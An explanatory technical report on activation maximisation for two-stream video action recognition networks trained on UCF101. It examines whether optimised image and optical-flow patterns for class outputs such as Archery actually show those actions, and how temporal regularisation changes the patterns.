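# Optimised motion patterns for the class outputs of video classifiers, and whether they show the actions they are named for

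## What is being visualised, and what could it mean for a pattern to reflect a class?

An action recognition network is a neural network that assigns a video clip to one of a fixed list of named actions, such as archery or flute playing. It computes a score for each action, called the class output, and predicts the action with the highest score. Most studies of such networks put clips in and look at the scores. In activation maximisation, a researcher instead picks one score, starts from random noise, and repeatedly changes the noise to raise that score. The network's trained weights stay fixed, and only the input changes.

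Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018) did this with a video network in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, producing a still image and a short sequence of movement for each action. They interpreted the results for the archery and flute-playing outputs as showing those actions, and concluded that the class outputs had learned representations "well matched to their classes". The strength of that conclusion depends on the clips used to train the network, how movement is represented in its input, and what "matched" is taken to mean.

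### The clips

The network was trained on UCF101, a dataset of 13,320 clips in 101 classes. Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) downloaded the clips from YouTube and removed irrelevant ones by hand, so the footage is typical of user uploads, with moving cameras, clutter and poor light. The clips last 7.21 seconds on average, at 25 frames a second and 320 by 240 pixels. Soomro et al. first classified them by counting local visual features and feeding the counts to a standard classifier, which got 44.5% right, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

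Three of the classes are running examples: Archery, BenchPress and CleanAndJerk (papers on the dataset run the words together). The two barbell classes are useful to compare because both show a person pushing a weight upwards, but the bench presser lies on a bench, while the other lifter stands and ends with the bar overhead.

Within each class the clips fall into 25 groups of four to seven. According to the official dataset page, CRCV's *UCF101* (CRCV is the computer vision centre at the University of Central Florida), the clips in a group come from a single long video, so they share things like a background or an actor. Training on some clips from a group would make the others easier to classify, so CRCV insists that each group be kept entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, and asks everyone to use the same three splits. Kurpukdee and Bors (2026), in *Two-Stream temporal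 transformer for video action classification*, report that the first split has 9,537 training clips, including those they hold back for validation, and 3,783 test clips.

That makes about 94 training clips for an average class, but they are less varied than one might expect because all the clips of a class, including the test clips, come from about 25 long videos. The rule about groups stops a network from scoring well by recognising a specific archer on a specific lawn from the training clips. It doesn't stop the network from relying on features that archery videos on YouTube tend to share.

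### Optical flow, and how to read it

The movement in question is optical flow, which records how far the bit of the scene at each pixel has shifted by the next frame, as one horizontal and one vertical number. A point at (u, v) in one frame moves to (u + dx, v + dy) in the next, and the flow field is the full set of these displacements. *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) treats the two components as two greyscale images. In its illustration, a close-up of a moving hand, the hand and a bow stand out in both images. The paper stacks the flow from ten consecutive frame pairs, so the network's input has twenty channels, compared with three for a colour photograph.

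Raw frames already contain the motion, but optical flow was computed separately because networks of that period extracted very little of it from the frames. On the first split of UCF101, Simonyan and Zisserman trained a network from scratch on single colour frames and reached 52.3% accuracy. Using eleven raw frames at once raised this only to 56.4%, while using ten stacked flow fields raised it to 81.0%.

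Flow contains no colour or texture, and when the camera is steady, it doesn't show anything that stays still. It does include the camera's movement, so if the person filming pans left, the whole scene slides right. Simonyan and Zisserman reduce this effect by subtracting the average displacement from each flow field. So for these networks, "motion" means motion in the picture, which is mostly but not always the motion of a body.

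A flow field needs a colour scheme before a person can look at it. In *Deep insights into convolutional networks for video recognition*, the longer journal version of the 2018 paper, Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues show it as a film in which the red channel holds horizontal displacement (positive to the right), the green channel vertical displacement (positive downwards) and the blue channel the overall magnitude. A barbell moving down therefore appears roughly cyan, and one moving up roughly blue. They stretch the values of each sequence to fill the available range, so a bright patch is fast relative to the rest of its sequence, but viewers can't tell its speed in pixels per frame. They prefer this scheme to the more usual coding by hue because they find it easier to understand, which they describe as an impression.

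An optimised motion pattern is a film of this kind that was not recorded by a camera. Every displacement in it is there because it helped to raise the class score or keep the pattern smooth.

### The network

Simonyan and Zisserman's two-stream network consists of two networks side by side, one for a single colour frame (appearance) and one for the stack of flow fields (motion). Each produces its own class outputs, the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one, and the simplest version of the system averages the two sets. Its weakness is that the streams are combined only at the end, after both have lost the information about *where* in the frame each feature appeared. *Convolutional Two-Stream Network Fusion for Video Action Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Pinz and Zisserman, 2016) illustrates the problem with brushing teeth and brushing hair. The motion stream can detect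 a hand moving back and forth and the appearance stream can detect teeth or hair, but telling the two actions apart requires knowing whether the hand is at the teeth or the hair.

So they joined the streams earlier. Each pathway is a VGG-16, a standard image recognition network with thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters (here 3 by 3) across its input and produces a map of where and how strongly each filter responded. Pooling steps between some of the layers each halve the resolution, so by the last convolutional layer an input of 224 by 224 pixels has become 512 maps, each 14 by 14. The patch of input that a unit depends on grows from 3 pixels wide in the first layer to 196 in the thirteenth.

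At that thirteenth layer the two pathways still share a grid. The fusion network stacks the 512 appearance maps and the 512 motion maps position by position, and another set of learned filters reduces the 1,024 maps to 512. These filters also extend over time. The network takes in five moments from a clip, each with a colour frame and ten flow fields. In the archery example that Feichtenhofer and colleagues gave in 2016, ten flow fields might cover the drawing of an arrow, and the five moments together might cover the drawing, the bending of the bow and the shot.

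Two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, follow the fusion layer. Each has 4,096 units, and every unit depends on the entire frame. The last layer has one unit for each of the 101 classes, and the values of these units are the class outputs. Because the class outputs come after the two pathways merge, an optimised pattern for Archery consists of an image for the appearance pathway and a flow sequence for the motion pathway.

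The 2016 paper gives the following accuracies on UCF101, all with VGG-16 pathways:

| What classifies the clip | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance stream alone | first split | 82.61% |
| Motion stream alone | first split | 86.25% |
| Both, with predictions averaged at the end | first split | 90.62% |
| Fusion network, one pathway after the join | mean of three splits | 91.8% |
| Fusion network, motion pathway also kept to the end | mean of three splits | 92.5% |

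These were very good figures ten years ago. Kurpukdee and Bors list 98.0% for a later two-stream network that was first trained on a much larger video collection. Researchers still use optical flow, though. Kurpukdee and Bors's own model, from January 2026, feeds it to a transformer (a newer type of network) alongside the colour frames and reaches 93.54%.

In the first two rows, one stream classifies 82.61% of the clips correctly and the other classifies 86.25% of the same clips correctly, so both must be right on at least about 69% of them. For roughly two thirds of the test set, then, either a still picture or the movement alone is enough. When a network with access to both classifies such a clip correctly, its answer doesn't show which of them it used. Archery is a likely case, since Feichtenhofer and colleagues chose it as their example of an action that can be recognised from a still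 image, in contrast to walking and running.

### What a match could mean

One can apply activation maximisation to any unit in the network, but most units have no name. The first example in the journal version is a unit in the fusion layer whose pattern consists of coloured blobs in the image and round things moving in straight lines in the flow. It responds most strongly to Billiards clips in the test set, followed by table tennis and soccer juggling, so "billiards" and "moving balls" fit about equally well, and no further fact about the unit would make one name right and the other wrong. A class output is different because its label fixes in advance what it ought to respond to. As Feichtenhofer and colleagues put it, "we know to what they should be matched", so it would be a discovery if the pattern for Archery looked like somebody swimming.

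However, the label records only what the people who built the dataset intended. Training pushes the Archery output up on clips with that label and down on the others, and the network can use any feature that separates the two sets. Simonyan and Zisserman ran into this with Hammering, the class on which their network did worst. The motion stream confused it with brushing teeth, because in both a hand goes up and down repeatedly. The appearance stream confused it with head massage, probably because both classes are full of faces. The hand movement and the faces both seem to have counted towards the Hammering score, though neither is hammering itself.

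So saying that a pattern reflects its class means at least one of three different things.

The weakest claim, which I'll call the resemblance claim, is that the pattern looks like the action to a person. For Archery, this means that someone watching the optimised flow sees a long curved object held upright and something shooting away from it, and thinks of a bow and arrow, preferably without having read the label first. Testing this claim requires showing the pattern to people.

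The reliance claim is that the network's score for real clips of the class depends on the motion that the pattern shows. If the pattern for Archery shows an arm drawing back and an arrow leaving, then removing only that movement from a real archery clip should lower the Archery score. Looking at the pattern cannot establish this, so someone has to alter real clips and record the scores.

The concept claim is what most people would understand by "the network has learned archery". It requires the class output to respond to the action itself across settings, and not to the things that accompany it in the training data. The Archery score should be high for an archer in a field, in a sports hall or on horseback, and low for an empty range with the targets still up.

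The first of these can hold while the other two fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that nearly all the archery clips in the training data show a mown field with a round target at the far end. Training could then make most of the Archery score depend on the field and the target, and a little of it on the movement of the bow arm, which helps with the few clips where the target is out of shot. The flow input cannot contain a field or a target, so maximising the Archery output through that pathway means adding more bow-arm movement, however little that movement contributes on real clips. Anybody would call the resulting motion pattern archery. But freezing a real archery clip, so that the flow is zero everywhere, would barely lower the score, so the reliance claim fails. The concept claim fails too, because the score would be high for a picnic on the archery range and low for an archer in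 a church hall.

UCF101 networks could plausibly be like this, although the numbers above do not show that they are. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (Karim and Wildes, 2023), a survey with a chapter on interpretability, cites several studies which suggest that the surrounding scene can outweigh motion in video models. Wildes also worked on the 2018 patterns.

The reliance claim can also be true without the concept claim, and vice versa. A network might depend on the drawing back of the arm but give a high Archery score to anyone who pulls an elbow back, including violinists. Or it might recognise archers in any setting by the bow and the stance, in which case it would arguably have the concept but would not rely on the motion in the pattern.

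High accuracy on the UCF101 test clips does not show which of these cases holds. The test clips come from different long videos than the training clips, but they were collected from the same website in the same way, so if the training clips of archery show a field and a target, the test clips will too. Clips that could tell the cases apart, such as an archer away from a range or a range with nobody shooting, are ones the dataset has no particular reason to contain.

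## How is an input optimised to raise one class output?

A trained network accepts any input of the right size, even one that no camera would produce, and activation maximisation makes use of this. Feichtenhofer and colleagues took most of their version, including many of its numerical settings, from earlier work on still images.

### From unnamed units to class images

The name comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They wanted to know what units in the second and third layers of a network respond to, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. One can look up the training images that give a unit its highest values, but Erhan et al. pointed out that this leaves several things open: how many images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each image the unit responds to.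 So they turned the question into an optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = r} h(\theta, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the fixed weights, and $h(\theta, x)$ the unit's value. The norm $\|x\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, is fixed at a constant $r$. Without that restriction, the problem may have no solution. For example, a first-layer unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so doubling the input's contrast doubles the sum, and this can be repeated without limit. With the restriction, the best input for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its own weights.

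Deeper units have no such simple answer, so Erhan et al. used gradient ascent. They started from random pixel values, computed how the unit's value would change with each pixel, moved the input slightly in the direction that increased the value, rescaled the input to the average norm of the training images, and repeated. They tried nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. When they increased the patch size from 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, the optimisation no longer settled on a single pattern. They suspected that the method had worked so well on digits and the smaller patches because those data are simple.

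Their networks had learned without labels, so none of the units had a name. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. The labels told them which unit to maximise for each class, and they believed they were the first to do this with an ImageNet network. In place of the fixed norm they used a penalty, maximising

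$$S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

where $S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $I$ and $\lambda$ sets the price of contrast. They began with an image of zeros instead of noise. Since the network's inputs were relative to the average training image, zeros meant that average, and they added it back at the end to get a viewable picture.

Images made in this way were often hard to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularisers for this reason, including blurring the image during the optimisation and setting weak pixels to zero. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, gave a more principled argument for regularisers. Training determines how a classifier responds to natural images but leaves its response to anything else essentially unspecified, so its response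 to an input that no one would ever give it is of little interest. Ideally the search would be confined to natural images, but nobody can specify that set. Mahendran and Vedaldi approximated it crudely by favouring images whose pixel values stay in a normal range, whose neighbouring pixels differ little, and whose pattern survives small random shifts.

One test of regularisation with human judges used a related technique, which reconstructs a photograph from a network's internal values. Thirteen people unfamiliar with this research saw pairs of reconstructions and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. At all four layers tested, some regularisation was better than none, and for very deep layers strong regularisation did best.

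Their images for class outputs such as goose and tree frog contained easily identifiable parts of the animal, but the parts were "fragmented and scrambled". Their images from VGG-16 had more washed-out colours than those from two other networks and tended to show much larger objects. Both pathways in the fusion network also use the VGG-16 design, so some of the look of the video patterns may come from that choice of network rather than the actions.

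### The loop

To make a pattern for Archery, Feichtenhofer et al. proceed roughly as follows.

1. Fill a colour image and a flow sequence with random numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, the image has 150,528 values and a stack of ten flow fields has about a million.
2. Shift the input by a random number of pixels.
3. Run the network forwards and read off the Archery output.
4. Run backpropagation, which goes back through the layers and computes, for every value in the image and the flow, how much the Archery output would change if that value rose slightly. This list of numbers is the gradient. The penalties have gradients too, which count against it.
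5. Change every value of the input by a small step in the direction that improves the total.
6. Go back to step 2, and continue until the input settles.

Training a network uses the same backpropagation, but to change the weights.

Adam, a standard optimiser, sets the size of the step in 5. For each value, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. If a pixel at the edge of the frame has a gradient a hundred times smaller than that of a pixel at the centre, plain gradient ascent would move the edge pixel a hundred times less. Adam would move both by similar amounts, as long as each gradient keeps the same sign. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a close relative of Adam for 300 steps, which they considered a cautious number. This took a few minutes for a deep network on an ordinary processor.

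The random shifts are there because of how the network shrinks its input. After VGG-16's five pooling steps, neighbouring positions on the final grid correspond to places 32 pixels apart in the input, a distance called the *stride*. If the input never moved, the optimiser could fit fine detail to one alignment of the grid. When the input moves by a different amount at every step, the same detail has to raise the output at many alignments. Mahendran and Vedaldi show patterns for the tree frog output of an older network with and without the shifts, and the shifts give larger and crisper structures. They limited the shifts to a quarter of the stride, which would be 8 pixels for a class output of VGG-16. Feichtenhofer et al. allow shifts of up to the full stride, 32 pixels, which is a seventh of the frame's width, so the exact position of anything in their patterns is not very informative.

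Details of the optimised input could also depend on the initial noise, so they should be interpreted with care. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the optimisation from four random starts for several units, and the results differed in geometry and style. For one unit, all four results looked like a vehicle's wheel, but the kind of wheel varied. The main figure of class patterns in the video work has one image per class and one flow sequence for each strength of temporal regularisation, so a viewer can't tell from it alone which parts of the bow in the Archery pattern would reappear with different initial noise.

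### The objective

The quantity that the loop increases is the unit's value, suitably scaled, minus the penalties. Feichtenhofer and colleagues write the problem as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{1}{\rho_l^2 \, \hat{a}_{l,c}} \langle a_l(x), e_c \rangle - \sum_r \lambda_r R_r(x)$$

with these symbols:

- $x$ is the input, an array of numbers with height $H$, width $W$, duration $T$ and $C$ channels, and $x^*$ is the optimised pattern.
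- $l$ is the layer and $c$ the unit in it. For the Archery pattern, $l$ is the class layer and $c$ is the Archery unit.
- $a_l(x)$ is the list of values that layer $l$ produces for input $x$. In the class layer these are the 101 class outputs.
- $e_c$ is a list of the same length with a one in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, which leaves only the Archery output.
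- $\rho_l$ is the receptive field size, the width in pixels of the patch of input that a unit in layer $l$ can depend on.
- $\hat{a}_{l,c}$ is the highest value that the unit reaches on a set of validation clips.
- $R_r$ are the penalties and $\lambda_r$ their weights.

Dividing by $\hat{a}_{l,c}$ is necessary because units have different scales. If one class output never exceeds 15 on real clips and another often reaches 40, a rise of 5 is proportionally larger for the first. After the division, each output is a fraction of its unit's maximum on real clips. $\hat{a}_{l,c}$ is the only term in the objective that comes directly from real clips, which otherwise influence it only through the trained weights.

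The division by $\rho_l^2$ has a large effect for class outputs. Their receptive field is 404 pixels wide (more than the frame, since the count includes the blank margins that the layers add), so the divisor is 163,216. For a first-layer unit, with a receptive field of 3 pixels, it is 9. As the formula stands, the penalties are therefore much heavier for a class output than for an early unit. This fits with what Mahendran and Vedaldi's thirteen readers preferred, but it also means that the penalties strongly influence the class-output patterns this report examines.

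One of the two penalties increases with differences between neighbouring pixels and, in the flow sequence, with change from one frame to the next, which has its own weight γ (discussed in the next section). Because optical flow is usually smoother than a photograph, Feichtenhofer et al. weight this penalty ten times more heavily for the flow than for the image.

The other is the energy penalty, which limits how large the input values can get:

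$$R_B(x) = \begin{cases} N_B(x) & \text{if } \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_d x(i,j,k,d)^2} \le B \text{ for all } i,j,k \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$N_B(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_d x(i,j,k,d)^2 \Big)^{\alpha/2}$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ give the position in the frame, $k$ the time, and $d$ the channel. The square root is the overall size of the value at one pixel, combining its three colours or its flow components. No pixel may exceed the size $B$, and below that limit each pixel pays its size raised to the power $\alpha$. (The sum as printed leaves the time index $k$ free. The natural reading is that every frame pays.)

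The settings are $B = 160$ and $\alpha = 3$, and the weight of the penalty is $1/(HWB^\alpha)$. The weighted penalty is therefore exactly 1 for an image in which every pixel is at the limit, and 1/8 if every pixel is at half the limit.

VGG-16 needs this kind of limit more than some other networks because it has no normalisation layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that in such a network, stretching the range of the input raises the activations in proportion. The optimiser could therefore get a high Archery output simply by adding contrast. A hard limit alone would prevent that, but they found that it tends to leave pixels at the extreme values. The gradual penalty keeps them away from the limit.

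Feichtenhofer et al. describe $\alpha = 3$ and $B = 160$ as Mahendran and Vedaldi's default parameters. The April 2016 version of *Natural pre-images* has different ones: $\alpha = 6$ and $B = 80$, with a separate hard limit of 160. Perhaps the video settings come from another version or from the code. The difference isn't trivial, as one can see by working out what a uniform image pays under each:

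| Size of every pixel | Charge with α = 3, B = 160 | Charge with α = 6, B = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 80 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 160 | 1 | 64 |

So strong contrast was penalised much less in the video work. The smoothness penalty was also weaker, because its weight for the image is $1/(HWV^2)$ with $V = B/6.5$, and doubling $B$ divides this weight by four. It seems unlikely that the weaker penalties turned some other shape into a bow, but anyone who wants to reproduce the patterns should take the numbers from the video papers.

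### Image and flow together

The Archery output depends on both pathways, so one backward pass gives a gradient for the image and a gradient for the flow, and both inputs change at every step. This differs from optimising the image and the flow separately, because VGG-16's fully connected layers contain units that output zero unless the sum of their inputs is positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a unit receives 0.6 from the appearance side and 0.7 from the motion side, less a threshold of 1. It outputs 0.3, and a little more of the right movement will raise it. If the appearance side supplies only 0.2, the sum is below the threshold, so the unit outputs zero and small changes in the flow don't affect it. The image at each step therefore affects which movements will raise the Archery output.

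In the layers before the streams join, however, an image pattern and a flow pattern printed side by side come from two unrelated units, and Feichtenhofer et al. warn that they do not correspond. The same is true of class outputs in networks that never join the streams. The journal version includes a later network of this kind, trained on Kinetics (a much larger collection of labelled clips), in which each stream has its own output for each action.

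Optimising the image and flow jointly makes it harder to study the role of motion, because the objective contains only the total Archery output. The finished pair does not show how much each contributed to that output.

### Why the score and not the probability

The network's final answer for a clip is a set of probabilities, so it might seem natural to maximise the probability of Archery. Simonyan and colleagues explain why they maximised the score instead. The softmax function computes the probability of class $c$ from all the scores:

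$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Suppose a network has three classes, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the first class has a softmax probability of 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. Raising its score from 2 to 3 increases this to 0.844. Leaving it at 2 and lowering the other two scores by 1, to 0 and −1, also gives 0.844. The results must agree because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

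An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, without adding anything that raises the class's own score. For Archery, it might mainly remove anything resembling javelins or golf clubs from the pattern. Simonyan et al. tried maximising the probability and found that the resulting images were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of this problem.

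Suppression of rival classes may not be the only explanation for the faint patterns. When $S_c$ rises slightly, $P_c$ rises by $P_c(1 - P_c)$ times as much. That factor is 0.22 at a probability of 0.665, but only 0.001 at 0.999. Once the network is nearly certain, raising $S_c$ further barely increases $P_c$, so the penalties dominate. This should produce faint patterns even if the optimiser never suppressed a rival.

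The raw score has its own disadvantages. It ignores the other classes, so a pattern optimised for BenchPress can also raise the CleanAndJerk score, perhaps even further, in which case the network would classify the pattern as CleanAndJerk. A barbell moving upwards could plausibly do this. The raw score can also rise without affecting predictions. If we add 5 to every score in the example, to get 7, 6 and 5, the probabilities don't change. A movement that raised all 101 class outputs equally would therefore not affect classification, but optimising the Archery score would still favour it. Movements that appear in the patterns of many different classes may be doing this, but a viewer who sees only the Archery pattern can't identify them.

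A pattern made from the raw score shows what raises the Archery output, which differs slightly from what makes the network score Archery above the other classes. For two similar actions, such as the barbell lifts, we would arguably most like to see what makes the network score one above the other.

### Deeper networks

In the journal version, Feichtenhofer and colleagues apply the method to several networks with many more layers than VGG-16, and they report two difficulties.

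One involves batch normalisation, a step that many deep networks have after each convolutional layer. During training it takes the values that a unit produces over a batch of clips, subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. This keeps the values in a manageable range and makes deep networks easier to train. After training, one can replace the batch statistics with fixed numbers. If the unit computes $wx + b$, and the mean, spread, scale and offset are $m$, $d$, $s$ and $t$, then the two steps together compute

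$$s \, \frac{wx + b - m}{d} + t = \frac{s}{d}\,wx + \Big(\frac{s(b - m)}{d} + t\Big)$$

which is just another layer of the form $w'x + b'$. Feichtenhofer et al. fold the batch normalisation into the preceding weights in this way and optimise the input without it. They say that this makes the deeper networks inherently harder to optimise. The folded network gives the same outputs as the original one with fixed statistics, so presumably the trouble is that nothing pulls the values back into range when the input is noise and unlike anything in the training clips.

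The other difficulty is that strides, which reduce resolution, accumulate with depth, so the gradient from a deep layer behaves at the input as if it had been sampled on a coarse grid. The random shifts fill in the gaps, so they matter more in deeper networks.

If a deeper network produces a messier pattern than a shallower one, the deeper network may represent the action less clearly, or the optimiser may just have done a worse job.

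### Hand-written or learned priors

All the penalties so far are hand-written. They encode someone's belief that natural images and flow fields are smooth and have moderate values, and they know nothing about objects. An alternative is to learn what natural images look like from data. One trains a generator, a second network $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$ (the code) into a realistic image. Then one searches over codes instead of pixels:

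$$z^* = \arg\max_z S_c(G(z))$$

The pattern is $G(z^*)$. Since the generator produces mostly natural-looking images, the search stays close to them. Feichtenhofer et al. call the results of this approach "visually impressive". The approach needs no extra penalties against the usual faults of activation maximisation, which they list as extreme input values, high-frequency patterns, and shifted copies of the same pattern.

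They still rejected using a generator, because the result depends on the generator and its training data as well as on the network under study. They wanted "the raw input that excites our representations".

This seems to me the right decision for their purpose, though the phrase claims a bit too much. In the earlier example, the invented network's Archery output depends mostly on a mown field with a target. A generator trained on sports footage would have learned that fields with targets usually have archers in them. If it were used to raise the Archery score, it could produce a field, a target and a complete archer, but the archer would come from the generator. The picture would look more convincing than anything hand-written penalties could produce, but it would be worse evidence about the classifier. With hand-written penalties, only the network's weights bring information about bows into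 the objective, so if several viewers who hadn't seen the label recognised a bow in the pattern, it probably came from the network.

When Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed the penalties in their reconstruction experiments, random high-frequency components took over and it became harder to see anything meaningful. Without penalties, optimisation produces inputs that look more like noise than like a bow, and such inputs can get a very high score. An optimised pattern is therefore not quite "raw", because it is one of a huge number of inputs that raise the output, and the penalties select it for being smooth and moderate.

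Researchers kept the penalties that made images easier to recognise, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* states this aim openly. That is sensible if the goal is to produce readable pictures, but it makes it somewhat circular to treat readability as evidence about the network. If researchers adjust a method until the goose looks like a goose, people will recognise it partly because of those adjustments. This is less of a problem for Feichtenhofer et al., who took most of their image settings from earlier work on photographs. But they had no earlier work to copy for the flow, and they chose the extra smoothness and the range of γ themselves.

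## How does temporal regularisation change the result?

In a flow sequence, the smoothness penalty weights squared differences within a frame by κ and squared differences between frames by γ:

$$R_{TV}(x;\kappa,\gamma) = \sum_{i,j,k,d} \Big[ \kappa \big( (\nabla_x x)^2 + (\nabla_y x)^2 \big) + \gamma (\nabla_t x)^2 \Big]$$

Here $\nabla_x x$ is the difference between a value and its neighbour to the right, $\nabla_y x$ is the difference from the neighbour below, and $\nabla_t x$ is the difference from the same pixel one frame later. The sum covers every position, frame and channel. Because the differences are squared, sudden changes add more to the sum than gradual ones. One jump of 10 adds 100, while ten steps of 1 add 10 in total.

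Feichtenhofer and colleagues use the two weights in three ways:

- With κ above zero and γ = 0, each frame has to be smooth, but successive frames can differ at no cost.
- With κ = γ, change in space and change in time cost the same. They use the values 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.
- With κ and γ set separately, the optimiser can look for movement that is smooth in space but changes quickly, or the reverse. They fix κ at 1 and set γ to 10, 5 or 1.

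Most of their figures show γ = 10, 5, 1 and 0 side by side, labelled from slowest to fastest. Because the flow also has the tenfold weight mentioned earlier, the penalty on a difference between successive flow fields at γ = 10 is a hundred times the penalty on the same difference between neighbouring pixels of the image (if κ is 1 there too).

The label "slow" is slightly misleading, because the temporal term penalises changes in flow, and flow already records movement. If water streams across part of the picture at a steady 10 pixels per frame, the flow there is the same in every frame and the temporal term is zero. If a hand shakes by a single pixel, right in one frame and left in the next, its flow changes by 2 each time, which adds 4γ per pixel per frame to the penalty. Speed does increase the penalty when an object travels across the picture. At each pixel that a ball passes over, the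 flow jumps from zero to the ball's speed $v$ and back again, which adds $2\gamma v^2$, and a faster ball also passes over more pixels. A large γ therefore favours steady streams, slow objects and things that don't move.

### A unit with one pixel

A small example shows what this does to a pattern. Suppose a unit depends only on the horizontal displacement of one pixel. In frame $t$ the displacement is $x_t$ (positive to the right), and the unit multiplies it by a weight $w_t$ and adds up the results. With a simple energy penalty, the problem is to maximise

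$$\sum_t w_t x_t - \frac{1}{2} \sum_t x_t^2 - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_t (x_{t+1} - x_t)^2$$

To avoid special cases at the ends, let the first frame follow the last. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every $x_t$ is zero:

$$w_t - x_t - \gamma (2x_t - x_{t-1} - x_{t+1}) = 0$$

Any sequence of weights is a sum of waves, so it is enough to solve this for a wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ per frame. For such a wave $x_{t-1} + x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\, x_t$, and since $1 - \cos\omega = 2\sin^2(\omega/2)$, the solution is

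$$x_t = \frac{w_t}{1 + 4\gamma \sin^2(\omega/2)}$$

Every wave in the weights therefore reappears in the optimised input, but γ determines how much of it is left. At the 25 frames a second of UCF101, the fractions are:

| Movement | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One cycle in 50 frames (2 seconds) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| One cycle in 10 frames (0.4 seconds) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
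| One cycle in 5 frames (0.2 seconds) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Reversal at every frame | 1 | 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.024 |

At γ = 10, temporal regularisation would barely weaken the motion of a barbell that goes up and down once every two seconds, but it would remove nearly all the motion of a hand that strikes a drum five times a second.

Now suppose that the unit's weights alternate between 4 and −2. This is a constant part of 1 plus a part that flips between 3 and −3, so the unit responds to a weak steady drift to the right and to strong shaking. The optimised inputs are:

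| γ | Displacement alternates between | Unit's value per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and −2 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.14 and 0.86 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.07 and 0.93 | 1.22 |

The temporal penalty γ determines which of the unit's sensitivities the optimised pattern shows, even though the weights stay the same. At γ = 0 the pixel shakes from side to side, and at γ = 10 it drifts to the right with a slight tremor. Someone who saw only one of these patterns would call the unit a shaking detector or a drift detector, depending on which one they saw.

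The exact fractions hold only for the example, where the energy and temporal penalties have comparable weights. In the actual objective, the temporal penalty seems to be relatively much stronger. If the flow's energy penalty has the same weight as the image's, and flow values are around half the permitted maximum, the printed settings make the temporal penalty several hundred times stronger relative to the energy penalty than in the example. Even γ = 1 would then be a severe penalty, and the largest change in the series would be from γ = 1 to γ = 0.

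A real unit also isn't a weighted sum, so changing γ may lead the optimiser to an entirely different pattern instead of a filtered version of the same one.

### Two units in the fusion layer

The Billiards unit described earlier, with its coloured blobs and round shapes moving in straight lines, seems to be a case of this. The journal version gives γ = 1 for that pattern. At γ = 5, the flow still shows round shapes moving, and the image has something like a billiard table as well as the blobs. At γ = 0, the flow accelerates in various directions. In the 2018 paper, Feichtenhofer and colleagues called this an "exploding" pattern and suggested it might correspond to the white ball hitting the others.

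They describe the unit as "fundamentally different" in the slow and fast cases, but also say that it appears to detect one spatial pattern of motion over a range of speeds and accelerations. These descriptions don't fit together well, because a ball rolling in a straight line and a group of balls scattering differ in direction and layout, not just in speed. It seems simpler to say that the unit responds to both motions, and that penalising change over time suppresses the scattering in the slow case. Such a unit would be useful for recognising billiards, where both motions occur, without having to detect the same motion at different speeds.

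The other example is a unit they connect with PlayingTabla (tabla are a pair of Indian hand drums). With κ and γ both at 10, the image has a beige blob in the upper part, and the flow has horizontal motion in the same place. They think this could be the characteristic head movements of a drummer. With κ = 1 and γ = 0, the image emphasises the drum, with shapes like hands and arms near it, and the flow oscillates rapidly where the hands would strike.

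The head movement at one extreme and the drumming at the other are what we would expect from the one-pixel example. However, both weights changed between these two patterns. A head is larger than a hand as well as slower, so a high κ alone might favour it. The fairer comparison is between γ = 10 and γ = 0 with κ = 1 in both. The paper's figure includes those flow sequences, but its discussion contrasts the two extremes.

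The rapid oscillation could also be partly an artefact. When Feichtenhofer et al. lowered κ and γ together for the convolutional layers, high-frequency patterns dominated and artefacts appeared in the background, especially at values of 2.5 and below. The series that varies only γ keeps κ at 1, so its γ = 1 setting has the weakest regularisation at which they saw these artefacts, and its γ = 0 setting has even less.

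Some evidence suggests that not all of the rapid change comes from the optimiser. Feichtenhofer and colleagues also optimised patterns for the motion pathway at several points during its training. After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the patterns hardly varied over time, but by epoch 60 they varied considerably more. If the variation came only from the optimiser, it would presumably have been there from the start. In an early layer, the spatial shapes stayed the same while the variation over time increased.

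When Feichtenhofer et al. changed only the penalty on the flow for the Billiards unit, the optimised image changed too. In 2018 they saw a black dot with skin-coloured surroundings in the γ = 0 image and thought it might be a head. In the journal version they say only that the image shows different structure. They take the change as verification that the unit links a particular appearance to a particular motion.

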